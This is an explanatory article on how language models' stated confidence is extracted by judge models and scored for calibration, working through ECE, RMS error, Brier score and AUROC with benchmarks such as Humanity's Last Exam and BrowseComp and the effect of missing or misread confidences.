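# Measuring a language model's stated confidence when a second model extracts it

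## What stated confidence is and how calibration is measured

Stated confidence is the confidence that a language model expresses in its output about an answer it has just given. Papers also call it verbalised confidence, and *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) includes both of its common forms, numerical probabilities ("80%") and expressions of likelihood ("almost certainly"). It differs from the probabilities that a model computes for each token, or word fragment, as it writes. Companies that sell access to their models often hide these probabilities, but anyone who can prompt a model can ask for its stated confidence. Researchers mainly want to know whether stated confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. For example, three quarters of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 75% confidence are correct.

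### One answer in four steps

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. One question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. Suppose a model replies: "Wout Weghorst, who scored twice that night. Confidence: 80%."

In the first step, the answering model states a number, here 80%, because the evaluators asked for one. Wei and colleagues requested an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100% in a fixed machine-readable format. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions, asked for three labelled lines for an explanation, an answer and a confidence.

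A second model, the judge, then reads the response and extracts the answer ("Wout Weghorst") and the confidence (0.80). The judge grades the answer by comparing it with the reference answer, which the benchmark treats as correct, and records a 1 for right or a 0 for wrong. Only the pair (0.80, 1) is kept from the response. Finally, a formula combines the pairs from hundreds or thousands of questions into one score. It needs many pairs because a single right answer at 80% confidence could come from a calibrated, overconfident or underconfident model.

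Evaluators divide this work in different ways. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, a single call to the judge returns the extracted answer, the grade and the confidence. In *When Words Fall Short* (2026), which tests ways of estimating confidence, the judge receives an answer that has already been extracted and replies only yes or no.

### Why a model does the grading

A program that compares strings could grade answers if every right answer came in one form. Exact matching is sometimes good enough, and *When Words Fall Short* uses it for one family of questions and a judge for four other datasets. But the Weghorst reply would fail an exact match because it contains more than the name. The SimpleQA grading instructions illustrate how right answers can vary. Asked for the names of Barack Obama's children, a model may write "sasha and malia obama" or a long sentence with full names and birth dates,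 and both count as right. If the reference answer for a citation count is 120k, then 124k passes and 113k fails. In technical questions, equivalent answers may also be written as a decimal or a fraction, or as formulas that look different.

People could recognise most of these equivalences, but there are too many responses to read by hand. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard lists 55 entries, each tested on all 2,500 public questions, which makes 137,500 responses. At one minute each, reading them would take nearly 2,300 hours, and many of the answers need a specialist. An automatic judge avoids this work, seemingly with little loss of accuracy on easy material. When Wei and colleagues read 300 graded SimpleQA responses by hand, they disagreed with the judge on two. However, they did not regard this as a formal study, and it checked grades on short factual answers, so it is not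 evidence of how well a judge extracts stated confidence.

### What "can it be trusted" might mean

Someone who asks whether the 80% can be trusted may be asking whether the judge copied the number correctly, whether it graded the answer correctly, whether this model's answers stated with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, or whether the number reflects anything inside the model, which might have printed 80% regardless.

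A published calibration figure compares stated confidence with how often the model is right, and it is accurate only if the confidences were copied and the answers graded correctly. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that the standard scores need only two inputs per answer, a confidence and a verdict on correctness. When a judge supplies both, its mistakes enter the score, and the score doesn't show that they are the judge's. If the judge had copied 8% instead of 80%, the pair would have been (0.08, 1), and the answering model would have looked severely underconfident. If it had marked Weghorst wrong, the pair would have been (0.80, 0), and the model would have looked overconfident. A wrong reference answer causes the same kind of error even when the judge follows it perfectly, and Wei and colleagues put the error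 rate of their own benchmark at around 3%.

Good calibration does not show that the stated number reflects anything inside the model. A model that prints 80% after every answer is calibrated by definition if it happens to be right 80% of the time. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn that stated probabilities may partly reflect instruction-following or the framing of the prompt. There is some evidence for this. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three openly available models and found that the stated values clustered at a few high numbers, even among wrong answers. Fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%.

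Stated confidence still carries information. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose with stated confidence, even though the models overstated their confidence throughout. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers and compared the models' stated confidence with their decisions to answer or abstain. Their stated confidence did not drop and its calibration stayed about the same, yet they failed to abstain when abstaining would have been the better choice. The paper interprets this as a usable signal that the models do not act on. That seems reasonable, although the steadiness of the stated confidence, taken alone, would also fit a number produced out of habit.

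### Calibration and discrimination

Write $C$ for the stated confidence and $Z$ for the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Confidence is perfectly calibrated if

$$\Pr(Z = 1 \mid C = c) = c$$

for every value $c$ that the model uses. This is a property of a whole set of answers, never of one. Discrimination is a different property: right answers carry higher confidence than wrong ones. It depends on the order of the numbers and not on their size, so a model that states 3% when right and 2% when wrong discriminates perfectly.

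Ten invented answers are enough to show how the usual scores measure the two. Four of the answers, including the Weghorst reply, have a stated confidence of 80%.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap (confidence minus share right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | +15 points |
| 80% | 4 | 2 | 50% | +30 points |
| 40% | 2 | 1 | 50% | −10 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, ignoring its sign, with each group weighted by its size. For $N$ answers sorted by confidence into groups, or bins, $B_1, \dots, B_K$,

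$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_k) - \mathrm{conf}(B_k)\bigr|,$$

where $\mathrm{acc}$ is the share of right answers in a bin and $\mathrm{conf}$ is its mean confidence. Here that gives 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.20.

RMS calibration error, the score that *Humanity's Last Exam* reports, squares the gaps before averaging and takes the root at the end:

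$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_k) - \mathrm{conf}(B_k)\bigr)^2}.$$

For the toy set, the RMS calibration error is √(0.009 + 0.036 + 0.002) = √0.047, or about 0.217. Squaring gives the 30-point gap more weight. With the same bins, the RMS error is never smaller than the ECE, as *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) states for the general case, so an RMS error below the ECE means there is a mistake in the arithmetic.

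The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence $c_i$ and its outcome $z_i$:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2.$$

A right answer given at 80% confidence has a penalty of 0.04, and a wrong one has a penalty of 0.64. The penalties for the ten answers add up to 2.72, so the score, their average, is 0.272. A lower score is better, as with the two calibration errors.

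AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. Pick one right and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(C_{\text{right}} > C_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(C_{\text{right}} = C_{\text{wrong}}).$$

Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher stated confidence in 11 pairs and ties in 8. Counting each tie as half gives a score of (11 + 4)/24 = 0.625, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Ties are very common because models favour a few round numbers. Without the half credit, this set would score 0.458, which would look worse than chance.

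*AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, notes that the Brier score equals the squared RMS calibration error plus a term called refinement, which is the average of $p(1-p)$ over the bins, where $p$ is the share of correct answers in each bin. In the toy example, the squared RMS calibration error is 0.047 and refinement is 0.225, which add up to the Brier score of 0.272. The match is exact because every answer in a bin has the same stated confidence. Refinement is small when the model sorts its answers into groups that are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, so the Brier score measures both calibration and a kind of discrimination.

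Both calibration errors depend on the bins. If all ten toy answers go into one bin, the mean confidence is 76% and 60% of the answers are right, so ECE and RMS error both become 0.16. The underconfident 40% group now cancels part of the overconfidence in the other groups. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, call this 16-point difference, with its sign kept, overconfidence. For their ECE, they divided the scale into ten equal intervals and put answers at exactly 100% in a separate bin. Other evaluators sort the answers by confidence and put a fixed number in each bin, 100 in *AugMix* and 40 in *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of proofs in theoretical computer science.

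### One without the other

Two models could give the same six right and four wrong answers but state different confidence in them. One might state 60% for every answer, while the other states 95% for each right answer and 85% for each wrong one.

| Stated confidence | ECE | RMS error | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The toy set above | 0.20 | 0.217 | 0.272 | 0.625 |
| Always 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.5 |
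| 95% if right, 85% if wrong | 0.37 | 0.539 | 0.291 | 1 |

If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and always states 60% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. A model that states 95% when it is right and 85% when it is wrong is poorly calibrated, yet anyone who noticed the pattern could catch every mistake by rejecting answers with stated confidence below 90%.

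In practice, a model's confidence can be close to calibrated but unhelpful. Ferrer et al. (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, asked models to grade student answers and state a confidence in each grade. On one dataset, the open model GPT-OSS-120B had an ECE of only 0.081 and an AUROC of 0.656. Its confidence clustered between 0.7 and 0.9 and its accuracy was 79%, so its confidence was close to its accuracy on average, but it separated correct grades from incorrect ones only modestly well.

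Both properties differ from accuracy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives two extreme cases. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error, while a model that is always right but always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of 100%.

Calibration error still depends on accuracy, because the gap between confidence and accuracy can shrink when either one changes. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models and found a mean confidence of 88% against 79% accuracy, but the excess was greatest on hard questions, and most models were underconfident on easy ones. *Humanity's Last Exam* is hard because Phan and colleagues included only questions that leading models had failed. In their first results, GPT-4o got 2.7% right with an RMS calibration error of 89%, which is the error a model would have at that accuracy if it stated about 92% confidence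 on every question. The top entry on the Scale Labs leaderboard now gets 54.8% right with an error of 39%. At that accuracy, a model that still stated 92% every time would have an error of about 37%. Calibration error can therefore fall a lot even if models' stated confidence doesn't change.

Comparing entries of equal accuracy avoids this problem. The second and third models on the leaderboard have accuracies of 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors are 20% and 51%. The RMS error is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so the second model's stated confidence must have averaged no more than about 67%, provided the judge read and graded its responses correctly.

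## How a judge extracts an answer and its confidence in one call

In *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE), one call to the judge produces everything the calibration formula needs. Phan and colleagues published the prompts for both the answering model and the judge, so anyone can follow a response through to the judge's output and see where the judge has to make a choice.

### The prompt to the answering model

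The answering model receives a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the question. Models that don't accept one get the instruction in the user's message. The prompt fixes the order of the three labelled lines, with the explanation first and the confidence last. This format follows SimpleQA. Scale Labs, which publishes the HLE leaderboard, sets the temperature to 0 wherever a model allows it, which removes most of the randomness from the responses. Scale Labs used different prompts for different types of question in HLE-preview, an earlier version of the benchmark.

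The confidence line comes last, so a model has already written an argument for its answer by the time it states its confidence, and a response that hits its length limit loses that line first. In one comparison, asking for a confidence did not seem to make the answers worse. In *BrowseConf* (2025), a study of web-browsing agents, the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 30.49% of a set of hard search questions correctly while stating its confidence, compared with an official score of 30.0%.

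### The judge's four fields

The judge is the 31 January 2025 version of o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. It receives the question, the full response and the reference answer. Scale Labs uses structured decoding, which restricts the judge's output to a fixed set of named fields. The table lists the fields in the order the judge fills them in, with the entries that the Weghorst reply from the SimpleQA example would produce.

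| Field | What the judge must enter | Weghorst reply |
|---|---|---|
| extracted_final_answer | The final exact answer, or "None" if the response has none | Wout Weghorst |
| reasoning | Why this answer does or does not match the reference answer | The names match |
| correct | "yes" for a match or a number within a small margin of error, otherwise "no" | yes |
| confidence | The stated score from 0 to 100, or 100 if the response has none | 80 |

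The judge processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, so the reference answer can influence which answer it extracts, even though the reference appears below the extraction instruction. If a response alternates between two names, the judge could pick the one that matches the reference. The grading rule guards against this to some extent, because it requires a "no" for any inconsistency or ambiguity.

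The reasoning field comes before the verdict so that the judge can compare the two answers before grading. Phan and colleagues instruct the judge to make only this comparison, and not to try to solve the problem or argue for any answer other than the reference answer. A small model can therefore grade questions that it could not answer, although it still has to recognise when two formulas are equivalent.

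The verdict is only "yes" or "no". The prompt does not define the "small margin of error" for numbers, so one judge might accept 3.1 for 3.14 and another might reject it. Scale Labs acknowledges that other judges and prompts could produce small differences in such cases and asks evaluators to document which ones they used.

The judge writes the confidence last, after it has written "yes" or "no". This order should make no difference when a response has a line such as "Confidence: 80%". It might matter when a response gives 90% for one step of the argument and 60% for the conclusion without saying which is the final figure. A judge that has just written "no" could be more likely to extract 60%, which would make the answering model look less overconfident than it is. This possibility is inferred from the format, not measured, but evaluators could test it by running the judge twice on the same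 responses, once with the confidence field first and once with it last.

Structured decoding guarantees the output's format, so the judge will fill in the confidence field, but the number may not match the one in the response. The format also needs a value for responses that state no confidence. Phan and colleagues chose 100, so a wrong answer with no stated confidence is scored as a fully confident mistake. Declining to answer has no separate grade, so small differences in wording can change the result a great deal. If a model replies "I don't know" and adds "Confidence: 0%", the evaluators get the pair (0, 0), with no gap between confidence and correctness. If the model leaves out the confidence line and the judge follows its instructions, they get (1, 0), the worst possible pair.

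### From the fields to a calibration error

The RMS calibration error uses only the last two fields. Scale Labs computes it using the default settings of an implementation from *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper on image classifiers. *PixMix* uses adaptive binning, which sorts the answers by confidence before dividing them into bins. Scale Labs does not give the bin size. If it is 100 answers, as in the related *AugMix* paper, the 2,500 HLE questions fill 25 bins.

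Bins of a fixed size can inflate the measured error when a model repeats the same few confidences. A perfectly calibrated model that always states 60% would get an error of 0 if all its answers were in a single bin. Over 2,500 questions, adaptive binning splits those answers into 25 bins of 100, and by chance some bins hold 55 right answers and others 65. The typical deviation in each bin is about 4.9 points, so the model gets an RMS error of about 5%. Large errors hardly change, since the same noise would raise a true error of 40% to only 40.3%. The effect would matter when comparing nearly calibrated models, but no model on the leaderboard is close to that yet.

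### Results from early 2025 to November 2026

In the first HLE results, from early 2025, accuracy ranged from 2.7% to 13.4% and calibration error from 73% to 89%. In April 2025, Han, Lee and colleagues reported in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that these two reasoning models had much lower calibration errors than their predecessors, and ran the same pipeline on easier maths problems to check whether the improvement was real. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, a peer-reviewed account of the benchmark, appeared in *Nature* in January 2026.

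By 24 November 2026, the leader's calibration error on the Scale Labs leaderboard had fallen to 39% and the runner-up's to 20%. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, at a setting labelled "xhigh", was fourth with 46.1% accuracy and was one of two entries with no calibration error listed. Among the other 53 entries, calibration error tended to fall as accuracy rose, as expected from how the score works. The 22 entries below 10% accuracy had errors between 69% and 89%, while those above 30% had errors between 20% and 57%.

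Six models answered between 18% and 20.4% of the questions correctly, but their calibration errors range from 34% to 71%. Accuracy can't explain that spread, and readers can't tell from the leaderboard how much of it comes from the judge. The leaderboard gives a margin of error for each accuracy figure but none for the calibration errors, and a margin based on the number of questions would not cover the judge's mistakes.

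Scale Labs does not state what it does when a model returns nothing or a call to the judge fails. An empty response can still go to the judge, which should enter "None", "no" and 100. A failed call leaves no pair, so the evaluators have to repeat it, drop the question or count the answer as wrong. Counting an unjudged answer as wrong lowers accuracy, but the answer can't enter the calibration error unless they also assign it a confidence.

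Two entries appear not to cover the full set, although Scale Labs describes every model as tested on all public questions. With 2,500 questions, each right answer adds 0.04 percentage points, and 53 of the 55 accuracies are exact multiples of 0.04. The exceptions are the runner-up's 46.50% and another entry's 24.37%. Their margins of error are also too wide for 2,500 questions. The margin on the 24.37% fits about 2,160 questions. Removing the 14% of questions that include an image would leave about that many, so this model probably reads only text. The runner-up's margin fits about 2,400 questions. Perhaps the evaluators dropped about 100 questions for which they had no usable response, but other explanations are possible.

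If so, the runner-up got about 1,116 answers right, and counting the missing 100 as wrong would lower its accuracy to 44.6%. Even if all the missing answers were wrong and stated with 100% confidence, its calibration error would rise only from 20% to about 28%, still far below the third entry's 51%.

The questions are also changing. On 17 September 2026, the Center for AI Safety, which created HLE with Scale AI, released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a continually updated copy of the benchmark. According to Scale Labs, the maintainers have spent a year correcting it with outside experts and have replaced some easy questions with harder ones. Both changes can shift a model's calibration error even if the model stays the same. When a wrong reference answer is corrected, some confident answers that had been marked wrong become right, which usually lowers the error. Harder questions usually raise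 it. A calibration error from HLE-Rolling therefore shouldn't go into the same ranking as one from the original 2,500 questions.

### Other implementations of HLE

Evaluators outside Scale often run HLE with their own software, and they don't all measure the same thing. Inspect Evals, an open-source collection of evaluations that the UK's AI Security Institute helped create, uses the same four fields and the same default of 100. Its documentation still describes a set of 3,000 questions, more than the final 2,500, and users can leave out the questions with images.

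In December 2025, Inspect Evals changed how its HLE code stores confidence. The earlier code stored the grade and the confidence separately. When a user ran the benchmark several times to average out randomness, the software combined the grades across runs but not the confidences. The maintainers moved both into the same record so that the calibration error would be correct for repeated runs. In their before-and-after example, the accuracy is 0 in both formats, but the calibration error is 0.95 in the old format and 0.70 in the new one. They may have meant the example only to show the layout, so the difference is not an estimate of the bug's effect. This kind of bug is hard to notice because it can distort the calibration error while the accuracy stays correct.

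NVIDIA's version uses only the text questions. Its documentation, *hle*, lists two variants with different maximum response lengths. One allows 8,192 tokens and the other 16,384, which matches the settings of an index by the company Artificial Analysis. A model that reasons at length may finish within the longer limit but be cut off by the shorter one before it writes an answer or a confidence. Under the HLE rules, the judge should then enter "None" as the answer, "no" for correctness and 100 as the confidence. The shorter limit can therefore make the same model look less accurate and more overconfident.

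A scorer by Hazy Research, a group at Stanford University, departs further from the original. It prompts the judge for one of three grades and counts only "CORRECT" as right. It marks an empty response wrong, but if the call to the judge fails, it logs an error and returns no result, leaving the answer unscored. It saves the grade, the judge's raw text and the extracted answer, but has no separate entry for confidence, so the saved data is enough to compute accuracy but not calibration error.

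### A reproduction of BrowseComp

Two implementations of a benchmark can agree on accuracy but not on calibration. The clearest evidence comes from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that generally require web browsing. BrowseComp asks for a confidence with each answer and has a model grade the answers. Inspect Evals' *BrowseComp* compares its implementation's results with the original results.

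| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, Inspect Evals | Calibration error, original | Calibration error, Inspect Evals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.6% | 0.9% | 69% | 56% |
| GPT-4o with browsing | 1.9% | 2.5% | 82% | 80% |
| o1 | 9.9% | 10% | 65% | 48% |

The accuracies differ by at most 0.6 points, but the calibration errors differ by 13 points for GPT-4o without browsing and by 17 for o1. Some of the agreement in accuracy is luck. Inspect Evals tested o1 on only the first 100 questions because the full set would have cost an estimated $350 to $400. With 10 right answers out of 100, the margin of error is about 6 points, so o1's match to within 0.1 points is a coincidence. GPT-4o with browsing answered the first 276 questions. The maintainers note no such limit for GPT-4o without browsing, which suggests that it answered all 1,266. If so, the choice of questions can't explain the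 13-point difference in its calibration error.

Different grades can't explain them either, because GPT-4o got fewer than 1% of the answers right in both runs. Even if the two judges had disagreed about every one of those correct answers, the ECE would have moved by less than two points. The difference must come from the formula, from the confidences GPT-4o stated, or from how each judge read them and what it entered when GPT-4o stated none.

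BrowseComp did not publish its formula for calibration error, according to Inspect Evals, whose maintainers chose expected calibration error (ECE) because it is common. Two later benchmarks don't establish which formula BrowseComp used. *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), a Chinese counterpart, sorts the confidences into five bins of equal width. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean counterpart, uses ECE with five equal-width bins and describes this as following both BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH.

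The number of bins would probably not matter much here. If a model is overconfident in every bin, the gaps all have the same sign, so the ECE equals the mean confidence minus the accuracy however many bins there are. *BrowseConf* found roughly this pattern on BrowseComp with two other models. Accuracy was close to zero for answers stated with less than 70% confidence and at most 53% for those stated with 90 to 94%.

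The choice between ECE and RMS error could matter much more. RMS error is never smaller than ECE on the same answers and bins, so if the original used RMS error, its figures would tend to be higher, and they are higher in all three rows. The size of the gap is also plausible for GPT-4o. If GPT-4o stated 85% confidence on two thirds of the questions and 0% on the rest, and got everything wrong, its ECE would be 57% and its RMS error 69%, almost exactly the two figures in the table. Those confidences are invented, so the example shows only that the formula could account for the whole difference.

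The formula alone is a less convincing explanation for o1's 17-point difference. o1 would need a very lopsided pattern to have an ECE of 48% and an RMS error of 65% on the same answers, such as stating 100% on just over half the questions, getting about 12% of those right, and being calibrated on the rest. But the 48% comes from only 100 questions. If the difference between confidence and outcome varies by about 45 points from one answer to the next, an average over 100 answers has a margin of error of about 9 points. A different formula and an unusual sample could together produce the 17-point difference.

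It is also unclear which model judged the results in the table. By default, the Inspect Evals software has the model under test grade its own answers, and the maintainers do not state whether they kept this default. If they did, GPT-4o and o1 each extracted their own confidences, so the two rows differ in their judge as well as in their answering model. Anyone with the saved pairs from one run could compute both formulas and find out how much of the difference they explain. Separating the other causes would also require the original responses, so that a single judge could be run on both sets.

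## Errors in reading a stated number

An evaluator reading a stated confidence from a response can miss the number or record the wrong one. Missing values are easy to count, but an 80% recorded as 8% looks like any other value, so published failure rates mostly cover missing values.

### Six kinds of response that cause errors

Evaluators extract confidence either with a judge or with a fixed text pattern, a rule such as "take the digits that follow the word Confidence". The table compares a simple pattern with a judge that follows the HLE rule of entering 100 when a response states no confidence.

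| Response | Fixed pattern | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| An answer with no confidence | Finds nothing | Should enter 100 |
| Text that breaks off before the answer | Finds nothing | Should enter 100 and mark the answer wrong |
| "Confidence: 90%. On reflection, 60%." | Takes 90, the first match | Can recognise 60 as the final figure, but has no rule that requires it |
| "Confidence: 0.8" or "Confidence: 8/10" | Takes 0 or 8 | Can convert both to 80 |
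| "I'm 95% confident the match went to penalties", with no figure for the answer | Takes 95 if it accepts any number near "confident", otherwise finds nothing | Can see that 95 belongs to a step, and should then enter 100 |
| "I can't answer that" | Finds nothing | Should enter 100 and mark the answer wrong |

Published patterns can produce the scale error in the fourth row. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models and published the patterns they used. The first matches "Confidence (0-100):" and extracts the whole number that follows, so it would extract 0 from "0.8" and 8 from "8/10". They prompted the models for a number from 0 to 100, which should make such replies rare. A judge can usually infer the scale, but "Confidence: 1" could mean 1% or complete certainty, and the rest of the response may not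 make clear which is meant.

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), a study of how to weight a model's repeated answers, quotes some replies that its own extraction rule failed to parse. The evaluators asked for confidence in a follow-up call. They gave the model a line ending in an opening bracket and took the first whole number before the next closing bracket. One model wrote "score) 70", which has no number before the bracket. Another wrote "analysis) 87 (commentary?) (final) 93". The rule extracts neither number from that reply. A judge would have to choose between them, and would presumably take 93 because of the word "final".

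### Measured failure rates

That rule failed on 27.31% of the replies on a 0–100 scale, across five open models and four benchmarks. When the evaluators asked for a 0 or 1, extraction failed on 12.82%. They failed to extract the answer itself from only 0.25% of the original responses.

On the 0–100 scale, the failure rate was below 1% for two models and between 19% and 56% for the other three. The model with the fewest failures typically wrote five tokens, little more than a number and a closing bracket, while the three with high failure rates wrote longer replies. Most failed replies still contained a number, so most of the missing values came from formats the rule could not read, and a more flexible extraction method could have recovered them.

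Tao and colleagues dropped 17% of responses on average. This figure includes responses with no readable answer and failures to score the hedging in the wording, so the rate for stated numbers alone may be lower. Some responses were dropped because they reached the length limit, especially when reasoning models had not finished their argument. For the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the researchers excluded up to 5,000 of about 12,000 responses. They showed that random samples of at least half the questions gave calibration results close to those of the full set. This check indicates that enough responses remained, but it does not test whether the dropped responses differed from the rest.

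Training can change how often a parser fails on a model's responses. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tested three versions of a small Gemma model on the same 498 questions and wrote a suitable parser for each. He could read all 498 responses from the original and 470 from a version trained to state useful confidences. He could read only 66 from a control version, trained on the same answers with the confidences shuffled, because it mostly wrote long explanations. Because the control's results rest on 13% of its responses, Cacioli warns that the comparison is not fully controlled.

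Missing values seem rarer in recent frontier models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, found a readable numeric confidence in 118 of 122 scored answers from Anthropic's Fable 5 in one condition.

There is much less evidence on how accurately a judge reads a confidence that a response does state. The most direct figure comes from *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (2025). Its pipeline selected sentences containing words that begin with "confid" and passed them to GPT-4o, which returned a score from 0 to 10 or the label "not_mentioned". Sentences with that label went through a second time. The output was 98.8% accurate against a manual reading of five random questions per model. If 1.2% of confidences are wrong, the mean can be off by at most 1.2 points on a 100-point scale, which would matter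 little in most comparisons. But the check was small, and the keyword filter would miss a phrase such as "I'm 80% sure".

*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports a manual check of extracted answers, though not of extracted confidences. Across 500 responses, a layered set of patterns extracted an answer from 98.7%, with a false positive rate of 0.9%. A similar check on confidences would show how many wrong numbers enter the data unnoticed.

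MedVision is a benchmark for measuring medical images. Its documentation, *LLM-judge output parsing*, compares a strict pattern with an LLM judge on the same responses from 18 models. The pattern rejected 23.0% of responses on tumour size, 26.2% on angles and distances, and 6.6% on detection. Adding the judge cut these rates to 10.3%, 9.9% and 1.6%. For one model, the share of tumour-size responses that could be read rose from 14.5% to 97.9%.

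MedVision also guards against a judge that copies a number wrongly or invents one. The judge must quote the sentence that contains the answer, and software then finds that sentence in the original response and reads the digits from it. Evaluators could use this method for a confidence line too, although it would not stop a judge from quoting the wrong sentence.

### What a missing confidence does to the score

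Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It states 20% confidence on 950 of them and gets 190 of those right, so it is perfectly calibrated wherever it states a confidence. The other 50 responses hit the length limit before a confidence is stated, and the judge marks them wrong and records their confidence as 100%.

If the 50 defaults form their own group, that group has a gap of 100 points and a weight of 5%. The ECE is 0.05 × 1, or 5 points, and the RMS error is √(0.05 × 1²), or 22.4 points. If the answers are instead split into equal groups of 100, the top group combines the 50 defaults with 50 answers stated at 20%, of which 10 are right. Its mean confidence is 60% and its accuracy is 10%. The ECE is still 5 points, but the RMS error falls to √(0.1 × 0.5²), or 15.8 points.

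The table shows the effects other treatments of the same 50 responses would have. All figures are in percentage points and are calculated on the assumption that right answers are spread evenly over the groups.

| Treatment of the 50 responses | ECE | RMS error, one group per value | RMS error, groups of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record 100 | 5 | 22.4 | 15.8 |
| Record 50 | 2.5 | 11.2 | 7.9 |
| Record 20, the most common stated value | 1 | 1 | 1 |
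| Record 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop them | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RMS error reacts so strongly because squaring leaves a gap of 1 unchanged but shrinks a gap of 0.1 to 0.01. If a share $f$ of the responses gets a default that is wrong by 100 points and the rest are calibrated, the ECE is $f$ and the RMS error is $\sqrt{f}$. Wrong defaults on 1% of responses therefore give an RMS error of 10 points. The effect is smaller for a badly calibrated model. If 5% of its responses get a default that is wrong by 100 points and its RMS error on the rest is 40 points, the total rises only to about 45.

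Misreading only a few answers can change the measured gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Fable 5 stated 90 to 100% confidence on 81 answers. Its confidence on these averaged 93.5%, and 88.9% were correct, a gap of 4.6 percentage points. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* excludes the four answers that gave no number. If the evaluators had recorded those four as 100% and all four were wrong, the gap would have been 9.1 points.

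### Choosing a default

One argument for recording 100 is that users may take an answer with no sign of doubt as certain, so a wrong one can mislead them as much as a wrong answer labelled 100%. The default also stops a model from improving its score by leaving out its confidence on hard questions.

This argument for recording 100 applies only to responses that contain an answer. A response cut off by the evaluators' length limit gives the user nothing to believe, and a refusal expresses the opposite of certainty. Sometimes the model did state a number, but the pattern or judge failed to recognise its format. Recording 100 in these cases counts truncation, refusal and formatting as overconfidence.

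A default of 100 is also hard to spot afterwards. When Scale AI ran the HLE pipeline on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, o1 and o3-mini tended to state 100% on every response. In saved data from such a model, a default of 100 would look the same as a stated 100. A label like "not_mentioned" avoids this. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), a study of training methods, the judge returns −100, which is outside the study's 0-to-10 confidence scale. Evaluators can decide later how to treat responses with no stated confidence, or report results for several treatments.

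Recording an unreadable confidence as 0 is not neutral either. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) does this for up to 5.9% of questions with one method, which could have shifted that method's results. The 0 adds no calibration error when the answer is wrong, but it makes a correct answer look as underconfident as possible.

The same study counts refusals separately, by looking for phrases such as "I don't know". It does not count a bare "none", because that can be the right answer. One trained model declined to answer 34.5% of the questions in one dataset. If a model states 0% confidence each time it declines, and refusals are scored as wrong, those responses have no gap between confidence and accuracy, so they lower its overall calibration error. At that refusal rate, an ECE of 30 points on the questions it answered would become about 20 over the whole dataset.

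*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* tries to avoid missing values. When its pattern finds no confidence score, the evaluators allow up to ten retries, then add "Confidence:" to the end of the response and let the model complete it. This recovers nearly every score. For the few still missing, they use the model's most common stated confidence, arguing that an arbitrary 5 out of 10 could inflate the ECE. Adding the label keeps the original answer, but a retry can change it, so retrying may favour answers that happen to come in the right format.

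Dropping the responses is simple, and several checks suggest that it often does little harm:

- *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) excludes any combination of model and format with more than 30% failures. Of the remaining readable responses, 91.7% stated at least 95% confidence. Counting failures as responses whose confidence never varies gave 92.7%.
- *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) requires a readable confidence in at least 80% of responses. Moving this threshold to 70% or 90% changed the models' average overconfidence by at most 0.02.
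- *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* compared dropping the missing scores with replacing each by the median of the model's other scores on the same problem. AUROC changed by at most 0.031, although most values were close to chance and had little to lose.

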